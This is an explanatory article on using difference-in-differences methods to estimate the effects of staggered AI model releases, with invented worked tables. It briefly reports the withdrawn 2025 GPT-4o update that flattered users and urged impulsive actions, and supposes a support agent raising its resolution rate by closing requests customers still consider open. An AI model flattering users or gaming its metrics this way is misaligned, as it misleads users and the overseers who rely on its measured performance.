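# Bounding parallel-trends violations when AI systems are evaluated on staggered rollouts

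## Treating an AI rollout as a difference-in-differences study

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a treatment that nobody assigned at random. The analyst takes the change in an outcome among those who received the treatment and subtracts the change over the same period among those who did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1840s and describes it as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Its running example is the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many states expanded it in 2014, others did so later and some never did, so researchers can compare changes in death rates across the groups.

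Companies that supply AI systems often stagger the release of new versions across their customers. Customers who first receive the new version in the same period form a cohort, and those who keep the old version for the whole study form the holdout. A staggered release therefore gives the supplier treated and comparison customers even if it never planned an experiment.

### Why suppliers measure live customers

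Suppliers test a version on fixed sets of tasks before any customer sees it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says such tests are fast and repeatable, and that engineers can run them after every software change, but warns that a test set can create false confidence if it does not match real usage. A test set can also understate progress. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-step coding problems, while the model's gains were in longer and more complex work. Once a system passes every solvable task in a set, its score cannot rise further.

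Research on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, suggests the same. *AlphaEval* (2026) presents a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from the requirements of companies that use agents in their core business. It reports a gap between research and production performance, and finds that no earlier benchmark fully captures agents as companies deploy them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the production agents studied depend primarily on human evaluation.

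Live measurement covers only the outcomes somebody chose to record. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had looked good on fixed test sets and in a small A/B test, which compares versions on real users. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the A/B test lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Difference-in-differences does not make up for missing measurements. If an AI support agent raises its resolution rate by closing requests that customers still consider open, the method will estimate the rise correctly and miss the harm.

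When access to the new version is assigned at random, the treated and comparison groups have the same expected trend. Baker and colleagues point out that an analyst then does not need difference-in-differences, because more precise estimators exist. The method matters for the many rollouts whose order was not random.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. A supplier sells businesses an agent that answers support requests on their behalf. Each month, the supplier records the percentage of requests that the agent resolves without a human. Cohort 1 receives the new version in month 5, and Cohort 2, which is the same size, in month 7. There is no sampling error, so each figure is the true average for its group.

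| Group | Month 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Cohort 1 (new version from month 5) | 50 | 51 | 53 | 54 | **60** | **61** | **62** | **63** |
| Cohort 2 (new version from month 7) | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 59 | **65** | **66** |

*Invented data: percentage of support tasks resolved without a human. Bold marks months on the new version.*

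A before-and-after comparison of cohort 1 counts other causes of rising scores as effects of the new version. Cohort 1's score rose from 54 in month 4 to 60 in month 5, a gain of 6 points. The holdout, still on the old version, also gained a point that month, as it did every month, so something unrelated to the release was raising scores, perhaps better help pages or easier requests. The error grows as the window lengthens. Between months 4 and 8, cohort 1 gained 9 points, while the holdout gained 4 on the old version.

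Usage of real AI systems shifts enough between releases to make this a practical worry. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared samples of Claude conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. On Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Part of the fall in coursework came from students' winter breaks, and a wave of new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The February sample coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone comparing average success before and after that release would have been comparing two different mixes of work.

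Users' experience with a system is another source of drift. In the same report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, with Claude judging whether each conversation succeeded. The gap was about 3 points within narrowly defined tasks and about 4 after further controls for model, type of use and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use the system better, but notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that users with poor results may have left. Learning would raise a cohort's score over time even if the version stayed the same, and so would the departure of dissatisfied users if the supplier averages over whoever remains.

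Comparing the two groups using only post-release scores is even more misleading. In month 5, cohort 1 scored 60 and the holdout scored 64, so the new version appears to lower scores by 4 points. But cohort 1 was already 9 points behind in month 4, before the release.

### Potential outcomes and the effect on the treated

Defining the effect precisely requires two scores for each customer in each month, called potential outcomes, only one of which occurs. Yₜ(1) is a customer's score in month *t* if the customer receives the new version on its cohort's date, and Yₜ(0) is the score in the same month if the customer stays on the old version. For cohort 1 in month 5, the supplier observes Y₅(1) and can never observe Y₅(0).

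The effect on the treated, or ATT, is the average difference between the two scores among customers who received the new version:

ATTₜ = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | treated]

Here E is the average over the group named after the bar. The ATT does not directly measure the effect the version would have on the holdout, whose customers may use the product differently.

The average also depends on how the analyst weights customers. A supplier can weight them equally or by their number of support tasks, in which case a few large accounts may dominate. Baker and colleagues estimate that Medicaid expansion in 2014 changed deaths per 100,000 adults by +0.1 when counties are weighted equally and by −2.6 when they are weighted by population. The first figure is the effect for the average county and the second is the effect for the average adult, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

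### The assumptions and the two-by-two formula

To estimate the ATT, the analyst has to fill in the missing average of Y₅(0) for cohort 1. Difference-in-differences does this with an assumption about changes. Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the new version, treated and comparison customers would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y₅(0) − Y₄(0) | cohort 1] = E[Y₅(0) − Y₄(0) | holdout]

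Two further assumptions connect these quantities to the scores in the supplier's records. The first is no anticipation, which means that the new version has no effect on customers before they receive it. Suppose cohort 1's customers heard in month 3 that an upgrade was coming and stopped maintaining their help pages, which lowered their month-4 score from 55 to 54. The true effect in month 5 would then be 4 points, but the calculation would still give 5. Baker and colleagues advise counting treatment from the announcement if the announcement itself changes outcomes.

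The second assumption is that there are no spillovers, so one customer's score does not depend on whether another customer has the new version. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) note in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the notation above already contains this assumption, because it gives each customer one score with the new version and one without, regardless of which other customers have it. If the release had raised the holdout's score by a point in month 5, the change in the holdout's score would no longer show what happens without the new version.

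With these assumptions in place the missing average follows from three observed ones. Cohort 1 scored 54 in month 4, and the holdout rose from 63 to 64. On the old version, cohort 1 would therefore have scored 54 + (64 − 63) = 55 in month 5. It actually scored 60, and the difference is 5 points. In general, for two groups and two periods:

ATT = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

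For cohort 1 in month 5 this gives (60 − 54) − (64 − 63) = 6 − 1 = 5.

Parallel trends can hold even when the groups start at different levels. Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which it does. A customer's score on the old version is the sum of a fixed level specific to that customer, a monthly effect common to all customers, and a remainder whose average does not depend on who gets treated. Subtracting a customer's earlier score from its later one removes the fixed level, so the formula still works if the supplier picks early customers because their scores are persistently low, but it fails if the supplier picks customers whose scores were about to rise. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) therefore treats parallel trends as a joint restriction on how units enter treatment and how their outcomes change over time.

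The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. In the example it means equal gains in percentage points, but an analyst could instead assume equal proportional gains. The holdout's score grew by a factor of 64/63 in month 5. The same proportional growth would take cohort 1 from 54 to about 54.9 and make the effect 5.1 points. By month 8 the proportional assumption gives an effect of 5.6 points, while the additive one still gives 5. Groups that start at different levels and keep growing cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the supplier needs a reason for its choice of scale. The difference between the estimates is small here, but it grows with the starting gap between groups and the length of the study.

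### What an event study displays

With eight months of data, the analyst can repeat the calculation for every month, always measuring from month 4, the last month before treatment. Each result, called an event-study coefficient, is the treated-minus-comparison difference in that month relative to the same difference in month 4. In month 1, for instance, cohort 1 was 4 points below its month-4 score and the holdout was 3 points below its own, so the coefficient is −4 − (−3) = −1.

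| Month | Months since the new version arrived | Cohort 1 minus holdout | Event-study coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −10 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | −4 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | −4 | 5 |

*Invented data: cohort 1 against the holdout.*

An event-study graph plots the coefficients against the months, with a vertical line where treatment begins. For cohort 1, it would show two points at −1 and two at zero, then four at 5 to the right of the line. In a real study, each estimated point would have a confidence interval bar. The month 4 coefficient is zero only because month 4 is the baseline, so it isn't evidence for anything.

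The plotted points to the left of the line show the pre-trend, the difference in trends between treated and comparison customers before treatment. Cohort 1 gained one point relative to the holdout between months 2 and 3 and otherwise kept pace with it. Under parallel trends, the plotted points to the right are the effects on the treated in months 5, 6, 7 and 8. The later estimates require the assumption to hold over a longer period. The month-8 estimate is correct only if, without treatment, both groups would have changed by the same total amount from month 4 to month 8.

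The choice of baseline affects the summary too. A common shortcut compares the average across all months after treatment with the average across all months before it. In the example this gives 5.5 rather than 5, the average of the four monthly effects, because the coefficients before treatment average −0.5. Baker and colleagues find a much larger discrepancy in their Medicaid data, where the shortcut gives −2.53 deaths per 100,000 and the average of the yearly estimates gives −0.70. The shortcut relies on parallel trends before treatment as well as after it.

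### The part of the estimate that nobody observes

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, write each coefficient as the sum of two terms:

βₜ = τₜ + δₜ

The first term, τ, is the effect on the treated. The second, δ, is the differential trend, which is the difference in trends, measured relative to month 4, that would have existed without the new version. There is no effect before month 5, so the coefficients −1, −1, 0 and 0 equal the differential trend. After month 4, the supplier observes only the sum of τ and δ.

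A coefficient of 5 in month 5 is consistent with an effect of 5 points and no differential trend. It is equally consistent with an effect of 4 if cohort 1 would have gained another point on the holdout, as it had in month 3, or with an effect of zero if cohort 1 would have gained 5 points anyway. Adding customers would not narrow these possibilities, because the example has no sampling error. The parallel-trends assumption sets δ to zero after month 4, whereas Rambachan and Roth limit how large δ may be. To justify a limit, the supplier needs to know something about the earlier months, or about how these customers came to be first, that restricts how far cohort 1 and the holdout would have drifted apart after month 4.

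## Choosing comparison groups when customers receive versions in waves

The invented rollout had two cohorts, a holdout group and only one new version. In real releases, the supplier's rules determine which customers get the new version first, which remain for comparison and how long the old version stays available.

### How suppliers stage releases

Some users try a version before its general release, as in the small A/B test of OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A general release may then move through subscription plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6.1 Sol went first to Pro subscribers, from 29 September 2026, and then to the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. On 7 October the company began bringing GPT-6 Sol to ordinary chats on most paid plans, and a day later it began bringing GPT-6 Luna to those on the free and Go plans. Because these two groups received different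 models, an analyst cannot treat them as two cohorts of one version.

Business customers often have to opt in to a new model. When GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to its coding assistant Copilot, the model stayed off for organisations on the Business and Enterprise plans until an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2026). Enabling it meant accepting that Anthropic would retain prompts and outputs, unless the organisation qualified for an exemption. The organisations that stayed on other models therefore probably include many with strict confidentiality rules.

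Under GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), most other new models have switched on automatically since 26 August 2026 unless an organisation has opted out. Before that date, an organisation could miss a new model because its administrator had done nothing, but now it misses one only if somebody decided against it. The group without the newest model therefore contains different kinds of customer before and after the change, even though it may look the same in the supplier's records.

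At cloud providers, when a customer receives a version also depends on geography and retirement dates. Microsoft releases new models first to deployments that can process data anywhere in the world, then to those that keep data within a broad zone, and finally to those tied to one region. When a version retires, Microsoft upgrades most remaining deployments region by region, on a published schedule. Customers can upgrade when a new default appears or wait until retirement. They can also refuse automatic upgrades, but then the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft moves customers off retiring preview versions with at least 30 days' notice, and they cannot opt out.

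### How a single regression can get the sign wrong

For a long time, the usual way to analyse staggered data was one regression covering all customers and periods:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is a fixed level for customer *i*, φₜ is the effect of period *t* shared by all customers, Dᵢₜ is 1 if the customer has the new version in that period and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the remainder. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression and read β as the effect of treatment. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate.

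With several cohorts, β is harder to interpret. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that it is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data. Some compare an upgraded cohort with the holdout, some compare an early cohort with a later one that is still waiting, and others compare a later cohort, as it upgrades, with an early cohort that already has the new version. The weights depend on the size of each group and on how much of the study it spends treated. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) stresses that this decomposition does not rely on parallel trends, since it follows from the arithmetic of the regression.

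The trouble comes from using already-upgraded customers as controls. *What Do We Get from Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions?* (2021) gives that comparison as:

(late cohort after − late cohort between) − (early cohort after − early cohort between)

When the early cohort is the comparison group for the late cohort, the estimate is the late cohort's change in average outcome minus the early cohort's, from the periods when only the early cohort has the new version to those when both have it. Under parallel trends, this equals the effect on the late cohort minus any growth in the effect on the early cohort. If the early cohort's customers are still learning to use the new version, their progress lowers the estimate.

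In one example, a three-month rollout has no holdout, and both cohorts would gain one point a month on the old version. The new version adds 2 points in a customer's first month and 8 in the second, because customers learn to give it harder requests.

| Cohort | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | **53** | **60** |
| Late | 55 | 56 | **59** |

*Invented data for two cohorts of equal size. Bold marks months on the new version.*

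In month 2, the early cohort gains 3 points and the late cohort, still waiting, gains 1, which correctly gives an effect of 2. In month 3, the late cohort gains 3 points while the early cohort gains 7, which gives −4. The regression weights these two comparisons equally, so β is −1. This wrongly implies that the new version does harm, although every customer benefited in every treated month, by 4 points on average.

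Adding a holdout reduces the bias but does not remove it. With a holdout of the same size that gains one point a month, β rises to 2, which is still half the true average because the regression gives no weight to the early cohort's 8-point effect in month 3.

According to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), the regression coefficient β is a proper weighted average of effects if each cohort's effect stays constant over time, even if the effects differ between cohorts. The survey describes constant effects as often implausible, but it also shows that the problem can be small. In one version of a well-known dataset on US states, the comparisons that use already-treated groups have a total weight of only 0.06. An analyst can calculate these weights before deciding whether to trust β, but there is little reason to start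 from the regression when better estimators exist.

### Estimating each cohort's effect separately

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start by defining the effect they want and only then choose comparisons that estimate it. Their building block is the average effect in period *t* on the cohort that first received the new version in period *g*:

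ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | cohort g]

With a holdout and parallel trends, this equals the cohort's change since its last untreated period minus the holdout's change over the same time:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | cohort g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | holdout]

In the eight-month example, cohort 2 upgraded in month 7. Its score rose from 59 to 65 that month while the holdout's rose from 65 to 66, so ATT(7, 7) = 6 − 1 = 5. No upgraded customer serves as a control. If the groups differ in recorded characteristics such as industry or size, a fuller version of the formula gives more weight to holdout customers who resemble the treated cohort.

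The other variant compares each cohort with all customers who do not yet have the new version in period *t*, including later cohorts. Callaway and Sant'Anna propose it for rollouts that eventually reach everyone, but it can also be useful when a holdout exists. Holdout customers may be unusual, as the Copilot organisations that refused data retention probably are, whereas later cohorts did eventually accept the version. However, the comparison group shrinks as the rollout proceeds. Liu (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD*, counts the controls in Callaway and Sant'Anna's application to US minimum-wage increases. The counties treated in 2004 have 2,184 controls until 2005, 1,961 in 2006 and 1,377 in 2007.

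Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's imputation estimator fits a model with only customer levels and period effects to the untreated observations, which are the holdout's full record and each cohort's months before its upgrade. Adding a customer's estimated level to the period effect predicts the score it would have had on the old version. The estimated effect is the average gap between actual and predicted scores after the upgrade. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) estimates the levels and period effects from the same kind of observations, then uses them in a second regression that measures the effect. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies the imputation estimator and Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator to open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor at different dates.

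For cohort 1 in the eight-month example, the three methods disagree even though the data contain no sampling error:

| Month | Holdout only | Not-yet-treated customers | Imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

*Estimated effect on cohort 1 in percentage points, if the holdout is the same size as each cohort.*

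Cohort 2's score did not change in month 5, while the holdout gained a point. Methods that use cohort 2 as a control therefore produce larger estimates of the new version's effect. In month 7, cohort 2 upgrades and leaves the comparison group, and both estimates fall although nothing happened to cohort 1. The imputation estimates are higher throughout because they measure from all four months before the upgrade, when cohort 1 was on average further behind than in month 4. Under exact parallel trends in every month, all three columns would be identical. Because the comparison group changes between months 6 and 7, a bound on the differential trend refers to a different comparison from month 7 onward. The same problem arises when the analyst combines cohorts.

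Combining the separate effects into one number requires a choice of weights. A plain average over all treated months counts cohort 1 four times and cohort 2 twice. If the supplier first upgraded the customers with the most to gain, that average overstates the benefit. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each cohort and then weighting cohorts by size. Averaging separately for each month since the upgrade has a different flaw, because only early cohorts contribute to the later months. In their illustration, the effect declines over time in every cohort but appears to grow in the average. They avoid this by keeping only cohorts with enough months of data, so that the same customers contribute to every month's average.

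### When every customer has been upgraded

Once the last cohort upgrades, no customers remain on the old version to serve as a comparison. If the eight-month example had no holdout, cohort 2 could serve as the control for cohort 1 in months 5 and 6, giving an effect of 6 in each. The supplier could not estimate the effect on cohort 1 from month 7 onwards, or the effect on cohort 2 in any month.

Retirement policies limit how long customers on an old model can serve as a comparison group. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in its programming interface on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the decision. Six months is its minimum notice for generally available models, but specialised variants get three months and previews may get two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, which leaves about two monthly observations after the announcement. Some OpenAI customers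 may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, but customers willing to pay for an obsolete model are an unusual comparison group.

Comparisons between upgraded cohorts still contain some information. In the three-month example, the misleading −4 was the late cohort's first-month effect minus the growth in the early cohort's effect. If the effect depends only on how long a customer has had the new version, the late cohort's first-month effect is 2, the same as the early cohort's in month 2. The early cohort's effect must then have grown by 6, from 2 to 8, as it did in the example. But this calculation assumes that the new version works equally well for both cohorts at the same stage, which parallel trends does not imply.

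### When the next version arrives first

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in two of ChatGPT's work tools on 22 September 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol in the same tools a week later. A supplier with monthly data would have no month in which customers used only GPT-6 Sol.

The analyst then has to define effects by sequences of versions. Call the old version A and its successors B and C, and let Yₜ(B, C) be a customer's score in period *t* after using B and then C. Several effects are possible:

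- **The effect of B before C arrives** needs customers who are still on A, and records frequent enough to cover the interval.
- **The effect of the whole sequence**, Yₜ(B, C) − Yₜ(A, A), remains estimable for as long as some customers stay on A.
- **The effect of moving from B to C**, Yₜ(B, C) − Yₜ(B, B), needs customers who stay on B. They and the customers who moved would have had to change in parallel if all had stayed on B, including in how much they were still learning to do with it.
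- **The effect of going straight from A to C**, Yₜ(A, C) − Yₜ(A, A), applies to customers who skipped B and needs others who stayed on A.

The effects of successive versions do not simply add up. If B raised scores by 3 points before C arrived and the whole sequence raised them by 5, C contributed 2 points only if B's effect would have stayed at 3.

Evaluators can often use forced upgrades to estimate the effect of moving directly from an old version to a new one. When two 2024 versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved the remaining deployments of one type to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. GPT-5.1 had not previously been available for that deployment type, so these customers could not upgrade gradually. Customers on a later version of GPT-4o, which kept running, could serve as controls, but they started from a different version than the customers who were moved.

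*Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) develops estimators for treatments that can change more than once. They compare groups whose treatment has changed with groups that started at the same level and have not changed yet. A supplier would therefore compare customers upgraded from GPT-4o with customers who have stayed on GPT-4o, and customers upgraded from GPT-5 with customers who have stayed on GPT-5. The result is the combined effect of a customer's first version change and any later ones, compared with staying on the original version.

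### Customers who switch back or mix versions

Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that treatment is irreversible, but AI customers can often go back to an earlier version. Microsoft keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date so that customers can return to it, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that restores selected older models for a limited period. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a standard option for paying users a week after launching GPT-5.

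Dropping the customers who switch back would bias the estimate, because dissatisfied customers are the most likely to switch. Suppose a version raises scores by 6 points for 80 customers and lowers them by 4 for the other 20, who return to the old version after a month. The average effect across all 100 customers is 4 points in the first month and 4.8 in the second, when the new version no longer affects the 20. Among the 80 who stayed, the average effect is 6. If the analyst keeps every customer in its original cohort, the method estimates the effect of receiving the new version with the option to leave it. This effect remains well defined when customers switch, and it is often what a supplier needs to know when deciding on a wider release. It does not measure how well the version works for someone who keeps using it.

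Many customers use several versions at once. Developers on Copilot choose a model from a menu, and one organisation may use three. Sometimes customers don't know which version they have. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the model behind the "Instant" option can change as newer ones roll out. The supplier can still estimate the effect of having access to the new version, given the mix that customers chose, but the effect of sending it a larger share of requests is harder to estimate. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends the method to treatments that vary in intensity. Customers who send 80% of their requests to a new version probably do so because it suits their work. They may therefore gain more from any given share than customers who send 20%, and the ordinary parallel-trends assumption does not rule this out.

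### The GPT-4o update that lasted four days

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update combined most of these difficulties. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the update's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users went from the old version to the update, then to the update with new instructions, and then back to the old version.

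Staggered comparisons were possible only during the rollout and the withdrawal, because there was no untreated group between Friday and Monday. During the rollout, an analyst with hourly records could have compared users who had the update with those still waiting to estimate its effect in the first hours of use. During the withdrawal, the analyst could have compared users already back on the old version with those still on the modified update to estimate the effect of removing the update after several days of use. This may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing the update, because conversations and habits formed over the weekend may have persisted.

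Monthly data would have hidden most of the effect. If the update changed some outcome by 6 points for four of April's thirty days, with equal use each day, the monthly average would move by only 0.8 points. The most important effect may also have needed more time to appear. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which no comparison within a four-day release could measure.

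### Letting the data choose the comparison group

A supplier with several cohorts, regions and plans has many possible controls, and more than one may match the treated customers' pre-release trend equally well. In the eight-month example, the holdout and cohort 2 followed cohort 1 equally closely in months 1 to 4, yet they give effects of 5 and 6 in month 5. With real data, choosing the closest match would mean choosing between them based on chance differences before the release.

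Hoshino and Nakano (2026), in *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Difference*, show that choosing the best-fitting control group can make an ineffective treatment look effective. They simulated studies in which the true effect was zero and every candidate control satisfied parallel trends, so a standard test at the 5% level should find an effect in 5% of studies. The researcher chose the best-fitting control and reported the result only if it passed a test for differing earlier trends. Among reported studies, the standard test found an effect in 20.87% when there were five candidates and 35.57% when there were ten.

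The errors come from choosing among controls by how well they fit. A control is chosen when the others fit badly, and in these simulations the random shocks that worsened the others' fit also moved the effect estimated with the chosen control. The reported studies therefore contained too many estimates far from zero. When five candidates depended on nearly the same shocks, the error rate was only 5.33%, so the number of candidates alone does not determine the error rate. A supplier whose candidate groups all share the same seasonal swings has a lower risk of this error than one choosing among unrelated regions.

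Their correction keeps the chosen control and the original estimate. It finds which other values of the estimate would have led to the same choice, then compares the actual estimate with those values only. In the simulation with five controls, this brought the error rate down to 5.06%. In data on police protection in Buenos Aires, the standard 95% interval ran from 0.124 to 0.031 fewer car thefts per block per month. The corrected interval ran from 0.123 fewer to 0.043 more, so it included zero. A reanalysis of US community health centres still found a fall in mortality after the correction.

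Staggered releases complicate this because cohorts share controls. The data used to choose cohort 2's control may also enter the estimate for cohort 1, so the choice for one cohort can change the uncertainty about the other. Hoshino and Nakano adjust for the choices jointly and let the researcher pool different sequences of choices that lead to exactly the same reported estimates. In an experiment with four cohorts, pooling shortened the typical interval by about 21%. A supplier can use the correction only if it has recorded every group it considered and the rule it used to choose. Fixing the control before looking at any outcomes makes the correction unnecessary. Neither approach protects against a control that would have diverged from the treated customers after the release.

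## What checks of earlier trends can and cannot show

Analysts can observe the differential trend only in the months before the release, so they test whether the event-study coefficients for those months could all be zero. Some check each coefficient's confidence interval separately, while others run one joint test. A study passes if the test finds no significant difference from zero.

Even perfectly parallel trends before an upgrade would not show that the trends would have stayed parallel without it, which is the assumption needed to identify the effect. Suppose scores in cohort 1 and the holdout moved in parallel for a year, and the supplier then upgraded cohort 1 first because those customers were about to rewrite their help pages. The rewrite would have raised their scores with or without the upgrade, and the earlier months would show no sign of it.

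According to *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020), how directly a test of earlier trends bears on the parallel-trends assumption depends on which version of the assumption the analyst adopts. If every group must move in parallel in every period, a nonzero coefficient before treatment is direct evidence against the assumption. If they must do so only from the last month before treatment onward, coefficients for earlier months offer at best a placebo check, which looks for effects where there should be none.

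Sampling error weakens the test further. In the eight-month example, cohort 1's coefficients for months 1 and 2 were both −1. With a standard error of 0.8 points, their 95% intervals would run from about −2.6 to 0.6. The study would pass because these intervals include zero, but they also include −2.5, which is half the size of the estimated effect.

### Trends that the test misses

In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth measured how large a violation of parallel trends the usual test can miss. He searched three leading economics journals for articles from 2014 to mid-2018 that used the phrase "event study" and found 70 with an event-study plot. Most lacked the data needed to reproduce the plot, and after further exclusions 12 remained. All 12 showed a confidence interval for each coefficient, but only one reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule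 out.

For each article, Roth kept the original number of periods and the estimated sampling error, then supposed that the treated group drifted away from the comparison group by a constant amount each period. A study passed the test for earlier trends if no pre-treatment coefficient was individually significant. Roth calculated the drift that this test would detect half the time and the larger drift that it would detect 80% of the time.

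A 95% confidence interval should miss the true effect 5% of the time. With a drift that the test detects half the time, the interval for the average effect missed the true effect between 9% and 76% of the time, depending on the article. With the larger drift, it missed more than half the time in 10 of the 12 articles. In the most extreme case, the bias from the smaller drift was larger than the article's estimated effect.

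If a study estimates one coefficient before treatment and one after, with equal precision, a steady drift pushes them equally far from zero in opposite directions. The test for earlier trends therefore has the same chance of detecting the drift, say 50%, as the study has of finding a significant effect when the treatment does nothing.

These figures apply to steady drifts. A drift that accelerates is harder to detect before the rollout and biases the estimate more after it, while one that levels off is easier to detect. Roth also notes that journals may favour articles without significant pre-trends, which could over-represent studies with weak tests in his sample.

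### Going ahead only after a pass

Considering only samples that pass the test can make the bias worse. In Roth's simulations, the average effect was more biased among samples that passed than among all samples for 10 of the 12 articles, by up to 48% for the smaller drift. For the effect in the first period after treatment, the bias was up to 103% larger.

Studies that pass a test of earlier trends can be more biased on average than the full set of studies, because the earlier and later coefficients share sampling error. Suppose the new version has no effect, but cohort 1 gains 1.96 points a month relative to the holdout anyway. The analyst measures each coefficient relative to month 4, with a standard error of 1, and tests only month 3, whose true coefficient is −1.96. If sampling error makes cohort 1's recorded score in month 4 too low, the month-3 coefficient moves towards zero, which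 makes the study more likely to pass, and the month-5 coefficient rises. If the monthly errors are independent and equally large, the average month-5 estimate is 1.96 across all samples and about 2.36 across those that pass.

The test still has some value. When trends are parallel, proceeding only after the comparison passes adds no bias, and the test screens out some comparisons whose trends diverge badly. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated data resembling those of online platforms, with a treatment that had no effect and a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per period. The analysis found a false effect in 72% of all samples and in 25% of those that passed the test, which is still five times the nominal rate of 5%.

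Several researchers have tried to fix the test. Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring the analyst to show that the pre-trend is smaller than a threshold considered negligible. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) proposes a test for its imputation estimator that avoids Roth's distortion if errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Those conditions are doubtful when the same customers are measured every month.

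*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) proposes that the analyst set a maximum acceptable pre-trend in advance. Mikhaeil and Harshaw assume that if the true pre-trend is below this limit, the later violation will be no more severe than the earlier one. Their confidence intervals widen with the estimated pre-trend and remain valid after the data pass the test against the limit. When they reanalysed a Vietnamese government reform, they reported intervals for two outcomes and declined to estimate the effect on a third because its earlier trends differed too much. Analysts using this method still need a reason to believe that later months resemble earlier ones, as do those using Rambachan and Roth's bounds, which have no pass-or-fail step.

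### How the baseline can create a kink

Analysts also judge event studies by eye. A steady drift should produce a straight line through the release date, so a sudden jump or bend there looks like an effect. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that this inference fails for the default plots of some popular software, which calculates pre-treatment and post-treatment coefficients differently.

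The table below applies the formulas to an invented cohort that gains one point a month relative to the holdout throughout. The cohort upgrades in month 5, and the new version has no effect.

| Month | Always measured from month 4 | Callaway–Sant'Anna default | Imputation default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **5** | **1** | **1** | **2.5** |
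| **6** | **2** | **2** | **3.5** |
| **7** | **3** | **3** | **4.5** |
| **8** | **4** | **4** | **5.5** |

*Invented data without sampling error. Bold marks months on the new version.*

The traditional calculation gives a straight line. By default, Callaway and Sant'Anna's R package compares each month before the release with the month just before it, but compares every later month with month 4. Its plot is flat and then bends upwards at the release, as if a growing effect had begun. The Stata package for the imputation estimator by default compares earlier months with month 1 and later months with the average of months 1 to 4, so the line breaks at the release.

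The later estimates are valid if parallel trends holds, but comparing them with the earlier ones, whether by eye or by formula, can mislead. An analyst who mistook the run of 1s for differences from month 4 would conclude that the groups had kept pace, and any limit on later drift based on that conclusion would be too tight.

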